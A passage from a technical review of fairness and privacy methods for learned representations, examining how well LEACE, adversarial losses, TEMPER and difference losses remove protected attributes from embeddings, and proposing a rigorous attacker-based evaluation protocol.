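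To find out how much an attacker could recover in practice, researchers tested eight methods on six datasets commonly used in fairness research. They tuned each method for its task with the fairness loss switched off, then retrained it with 11 different weights on that loss, from 0 to 1. They repeated this for 15 splits of the data into training and test sets. For each trained model, an automated machine learning program searched for the best way to predict the protected attribute from the second-to-last layer, choosing the preprocessing, the type of classifier and its settings. The study involved about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 runs of the automated attacker.

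Attackers performed close to chance against four methods when the fairness loss had a high weight. Two of these methods add randomness through a variational autoencoder, and the other two limit each unit to a few values, one with random sampling and one without. Attackers often performed well above chance against the other four methods: an adversarial classifier, a normalizing flow (a network built from invertible steps), Deep Domain Confusion, and *Learning Fair Representations*, the 2013 method that started this line of research.

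None of the eight methods uses a difference loss or another orthogonality penalty. But the adversarial classifier uses gradient reversal, and Deep Domain Confusion penalises the MMD between groups. These are the two similarity losses in the published domain separation networks. The test used tables of personal data instead of images, but it gives little reason to trust either loss to remove an attribute.

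The theorem probably does not fully explain the failures, because an adversarial classifier with ReLU units also failed to remove the protected attribute consistently. The results again show that fair decisions do not guarantee codes that hide the attribute. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, the adversarial classifier had the best trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment, but its codes still revealed the attribute.

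### Linear erasure against two kinds of attacker

The difference loss can at best guarantee protection against linear probes, which LEACE guarantees directly. Two studies from 2026 show that this protection can be weak. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues applied LEACE to the embeddings that a face recognition system stores for comparing photographs. In the other study, He and colleagues applied it to embeddings of chest X-rays from three pretrained encoders, to hide whether the patient had a chest tube. Both teams then trained new attackers on the erased embeddings.

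| Embedding | Attribute | Measure | Logistic attacker | Multilayer attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Gender | Balanced accuracy | 48.0% | 96.0% |
| DINOv2 | Chest tube | Conditional AUC | 0.608 | 0.723 |
| BiomedCLIP | Chest tube | Conditional AUC | 0.588 | 0.731 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest tube | Conditional AUC | 0.606 | 0.771 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each group, so guessing scores 50%. On the faces, the multilayer attacker scored 95.8% before erasure and was just as accurate afterwards. The logistic attacker scored only 65.1% before erasure, so a linear probe would have greatly underestimated the leakage even before any attempt to hide gender.

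### Leakage that the task label hides

The X-ray figures use a stricter measure because the task and the attribute are closely related. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, for which a chest tube is a common treatment. Of the patients' images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. An attacker who knows only the diagnosis can therefore reach an AUC of

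$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.88 - 0.11}{2} \approx 0.89.$$

He and colleagues call an attack unconditional if the attacker sees only the embedding. In a conditional attack, the attacker also knows the true diagnosis, and the score counts only comparisons between images with the same diagnosis. If $n_{y1}$ and $n_{y0}$ are the numbers of images with and without a tube among those with diagnosis $y$, the conditional AUC is

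$$\sum_y v_y\,\mathrm{AUC}(z \mid y), \qquad v_y = \frac{n_{y1}n_{y0}}{\sum_u n_{u1}n_{u0}}.$$

The diagnosis alone scores 0.5 on this measure, so anything higher comes from the embedding. For RAD-DINO after LEACE, the conditional attack scored 0.771, so the embedding still revealed information beyond the diagnosis. The unconditional attack didn't show this, because its score of 0.804 was below the 0.89 available from the diagnosis alone. It did poorly at comparing patients with different diagnoses, which hid its success among patients with the same one.

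The CIFAR scores of Sarhan and colleagues were close to the floor set by the task label, but they could hide information in the same way, even if the probe was good.

Erasure can even create conditional leakage. A code that contains only the earlier happiness score $s$ carries no information about dialect among tweets with the same sentiment. On the skewed tweets, linear erasure subtracts the part of $s$ that dialect predicts, leaving $s - 0.6d$. Among happy tweets, the new score averages 0.4 in one dialect and 1.6 in the other, so someone who knows the sentiment can now tell the dialects apart with an AUC of 0.80.

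He and colleagues tested a published method for medical embeddings that performs this kind of subtraction. The method made a conditional attack by a multilayer network more successful for all three encoders. The AUC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO, from 0.814 to 0.880 for DINOv2, and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP.

They also prove that the conflict is unavoidable for linear predictions. Suppose a linear score averages $g_1$ for positive examples and $g_0$ for negative ones, regardless of group. If the shares of positives in the two groups are $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$, the average scores of the groups differ by

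$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(g_1 - g_0).$$

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. When the groups have different shares of positives, $g_1$ must equal $g_0$, so the score has the same average for positives and negatives. A useful linear score must therefore differ between groups within at least one task label. The proof does not depend on how the code became linearly guarded, so it also applies to a difference loss that removes all covariance with the attribute.

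Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the average difference between groups separately within each diagnosis. With RAD-DINO, a linear classifier detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.907 before erasure, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after TC-LEACE. The strongest conditional attack worked about equally well after either method (0.771 and 0.767). TC-LEACE therefore preserved more diagnostic information but did not stop nonlinear attacks.

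Nonlinear attacks were even more successful on photographs of celebrities, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly related. Across 85 pairs and four encoders, LEACE left at least 91.5% of the conditional leakage, measured as the amount by which AUC exceeded 0.5. Because the relationships were weaker, knowing the task label made little difference to these results.

### Attacking a different code from the one that training protects

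An attribute classifier can fail during training only because it receives a different code from the one the system releases. Öztürk and colleagues showed this with an experimental variant of their method. The encoder produced an average and a standard deviation for each coordinate. During training, the privacy loss acted on a random draw from the distribution these defined, but the stored face template used only the average, scaled to length 1.

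At four privacy weights, the classifier used in training identified gender at most 51.8% of the time, while a new multilayer attacker given the stored templates identified it at least 62.2% of the time. Random noise can explain such a gap. If a coordinate averages +0.1 for one gender and −0.1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, a classifier can identify the gender from a single draw only 54% of the time, but from the average every time.

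The same precaution applies to the difference loss. The released domain separation code centres the codes and divides them by their lengths before computing the penalty, but the task classifier receives the codes unprocessed. An attack on the processed codes would miss any information in the original averages and lengths.

In the main version of TEMPER, the privacy loss acts directly on the stored template. The model uses a template code and a second code for the attribute, and a decoder reconstructs the face embedding from both. A classifier is trained to predict the attribute from the template, while the encoder is trained to make the classifier's predictions uncertain. The classifier also trains on templates saved from earlier steps, to keep the encoder from storing the attribute in a form that the current classifier no longer detects.

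With TEMPER, the best of four kinds of attacker predicted gender with at most 52.5% balanced accuracy. At that level of leakage, the system still recognised 82.4% of pairs of photographs of the same person, at a threshold that wrongly accepted one in 1,000 pairs of different people. The best earlier method recognised 76.7% at the same level of leakage. With no gender information removed, the system recognised 97.6%.

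The second code contributed little to this result. Without the autoencoder, which includes that code, one version of TEMPER recognised 81.1% of matching pairs instead of 81.0%, and gender leakage rose from 51.7% to 52.6%. Leakage varied by up to 0.8 points when Öztürk and colleagues repeated training with different random seeds, so this 0.9-point rise may be mostly noise. Saving earlier templates also made little difference. In a version without the autoencoder, leakage was 54.5% with saved templates and 54.1% without. Starting from the main directions of variation in the embeddings mattered much more, as did a loss that preserved similarities between photographs of the same person.

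They also retested PFRNet, an earlier face recognition method whose design resembles domain separation. It has one code for identity, another for the attribute, a decoder that uses both, and a penalty that makes the averages and variances of the identity code similar across groups. Whenever PFRNet reduced gender leakage below 92%, it recognised fewer than 0.1% of matching pairs. With the strongest penalty, nearly all faces had the same template. These results come from a reimplementation because PFRNet's source code is not public. PFRNet also has no difference loss, but the results show that a second code and a decoder do not guarantee a useful separation.

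Compression alone was a surprisingly strong alternative. Keeping only the 22 main directions of the 512-number embeddings, without using gender labels, reduced leakage from 96.0% to 58.4%, and the system still recognised 82.3% of matching pairs. Any method that produces a short code should therefore be compared with a code of the same length made without attribute labels.

### How the choice of attacker changes the result

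More complex attackers are not always stronger. Tai (2026), in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, tried to recover the frequency content of brain recordings from three pretrained encoders. Frequency content is a property of the signal, not a protected attribute, but the comparison is useful for choosing attackers. The table shows how much more strongly the predictions correlated with the true values than predictions from meaningless control embeddings did.

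| Encoder | Linear regression | Nearest neighbours | Ordinary network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT | 0.859 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.753 |
| LaBraM | 0.566 | 0.756 | 0.617 | 0.487 |
| EEGPT | 0.536 | 0.587 | 0.597 | 0.547 |

The larger network was not the most accurate attacker on any of the three encoders, and on two of them it did worse than linear regression. An auditor who used only that network would have underestimated the leakage from all three encoders.

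George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, found a similar pattern when they tried to remove people's identities from general image embeddings. They averaged each person's embeddings and projected out the 192 or 256 main directions in which these averages differed. They then measured how often attackers correctly matched two photographs of the same person at a very low target rate of false matches.

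For embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, a linear attacker's success on one dataset fell from 19.8% to 13.0%, and a multilayer attacker's fell from 26.9% to 0.5%. George and colleagues suggest that the projection also removed signal that moderately powerful nonlinear attackers use, but caution that this is no guarantee. The multilayer attacker's 0.5% is weak evidence of removal, because it missed information that the linear attacker still used to succeed 13.0% of the time.

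Even the linear result is uncertain, because another of their tables gives 3.5% for what appears to be the same encoder, dataset, projection and attacker. The dataset also had only about 6,400 test pairs of different people, too few to measure the target rate of one false match in 10,000.

How an auditor selects and prepares an attacker can matter as much as its type. He and colleagues used validation data to choose between a logistic and a multilayer attacker, but the data contained only one to nine images with a tube and no collapsed lung. They therefore had to choose by unconditional performance, which sometimes favoured the logistic attacker. For DINOv2, the selected attackers scored 0.671, while the multilayer attacker alone scored 0.723. In one test, Öztürk and colleagues trained a deep network without rescaling its inputs or balancing the classes, and it assigned every photograph to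 the majority gender.

Measured leakage also depends on the attackers' training data. Öztürk and colleagues normally trained their attackers on one collection of photographs and tested them on others. When they instead trained attackers on half the people in a test collection and tested them on the other half, the attackers' balanced accuracy at identifying ethnicity rose from 36.2% to 53.4% against one version of TEMPER. Ethnicity was divided into four groups, so guessing would score 25%.

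Testing on people who also appear in the attacker's training data can overstate the risk to people it was not trained on, because the attacker may recognise the person instead of reading the attribute from the code. In Tai's experiment, the ordinary network's score for LaBraM fell from 0.617 to 0.320 when the test used new people, which is still clear leakage.

### What carries over to the difference loss

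None of the attacks in this section targeted a model trained with a penalty on the overlap between shared and private codes. Three experiments discussed earlier come close, but Han and colleagues used their penalty to separate adversaries from one another, and Tang and colleagues and Burns and colleagues applied theirs to the angle between each input's two codes. Deng and colleagues' X-ray model would have been a good test, but they reported no attack on its shared code.

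The warning about adversaries also applies to domain separation networks, because they can use the same kind of adversary as their similarity loss. That adversary's failure during training would be no better evidence of removal than it was for Elazar and Goldberg.

The limits of linear guardedness also apply to difference losses, but the 96.0% recovery of gender after LEACE does not predict the recovery rate for a network trained with a difference loss. LEACE changes finished embeddings as little as possible. A difference loss changes the encoder during training and penalises overlap with everything in the private code, so it might remove more information. It might also remove less, since its effect depends on what the private code contains.

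The results for TEMPER and PFRNet are even weaker evidence. They show that a second code can be unnecessary or ineffective in these two designs, but neither design penalises overlap between the codes.

### An adequate test of the difference loss

A test has to separate the effect of the difference loss from that of the rest of the model. In the tweet example, this would take at least five kinds of code, all of the same length.

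| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Task loss only | Shows how much dialect an ordinary encoder keeps |
| Compressed codes from an ordinary encoder | Shows how much leakage falls through compression alone |
| Full model without the difference loss | Keeps the private encoder, decoder and similarity loss |
| Full model | Shows the effect of adding the difference loss |
| Full model without the similarity loss | Shows whether the difference loss works without direct pressure to hide dialect |

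The most important comparison is between the full model with and without the difference loss. The researcher should tune both versions equally and train each several times. In Han and colleagues' experiment, dialect leakage had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points between runs. With the same variation and ten runs of each version, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.2 points, which is small enough to detect a modest effect.

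After training, the researcher should freeze the encoder and attack exactly what the system would release, whether that is random codes or averages. Attackers should include logistic regression, nearest neighbours, a kernel method, decision trees and neural networks of several sizes. Each needs rescaled inputs and its own tuning on validation data. The researcher should then report every attacker's test results, not just those of one chosen in advance.

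Each attacker should also train on different amounts of data, for example 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 labelled tweets. Suppose, in a weaker version of the earlier sign example, that dialect has a correlation of 0.1 with the product of two coordinates in a code of 100 numbers. There are 4,950 possible pairs. With 1,000 tweets, the largest accidental correlation among them would typically be about 0.12, enough to hide the real one. It would fall to about 0.04 with 10,000 tweets, and the real correlation would stand out. If accuracy is still rising at the largest sample size, an attacker with more data would probably recover more.

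To account for the task label, the attacker should receive the true sentiment as well as the code. Öztürk and colleagues prove that an attacker's average log loss gives a lower limit on the information in the code. The same argument works when the sentiment $y$ is known:

$$I(h_c; z \mid y) \ge H(z \mid y) - E\left[-\log_2 q(z \mid h_c, y)\right].$$

$H(z \mid y)$ is the uncertainty about dialect that remains once the sentiment is known, and $q$ is the attacker's predicted probability. In the skewed tweets, this uncertainty is 0.72 bits. If an attacker with the code has a log loss of 0.65 bits on new tweets, the code contains at least 0.07 bits of information about dialect beyond what the sentiment provides. A log loss of 0.72 bits gives a lower limit of zero, which holds for any code and so does not show that dialect was removed.

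Two checks help interpret a low score. Training attackers on shuffled dialect labels shows how high they can score by chance. Using this method, He and colleagues found that a conditional AUC on the X-rays had to exceed about 0.58 to be distinguishable from noise. Adding a known nonlinear pattern to the code shows whether the attackers can detect one of that strength. If they can't, their failure to find dialect is only weak evidence that the code doesn't contain it.

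Finally, the attackers should be tested on tweets by authors who are not in the training data, including some tweets from another period or collection. Some attackers should also be trained on data from that other collection, since a real attacker may have labelled examples that resemble the target more closely than the developer's data do.
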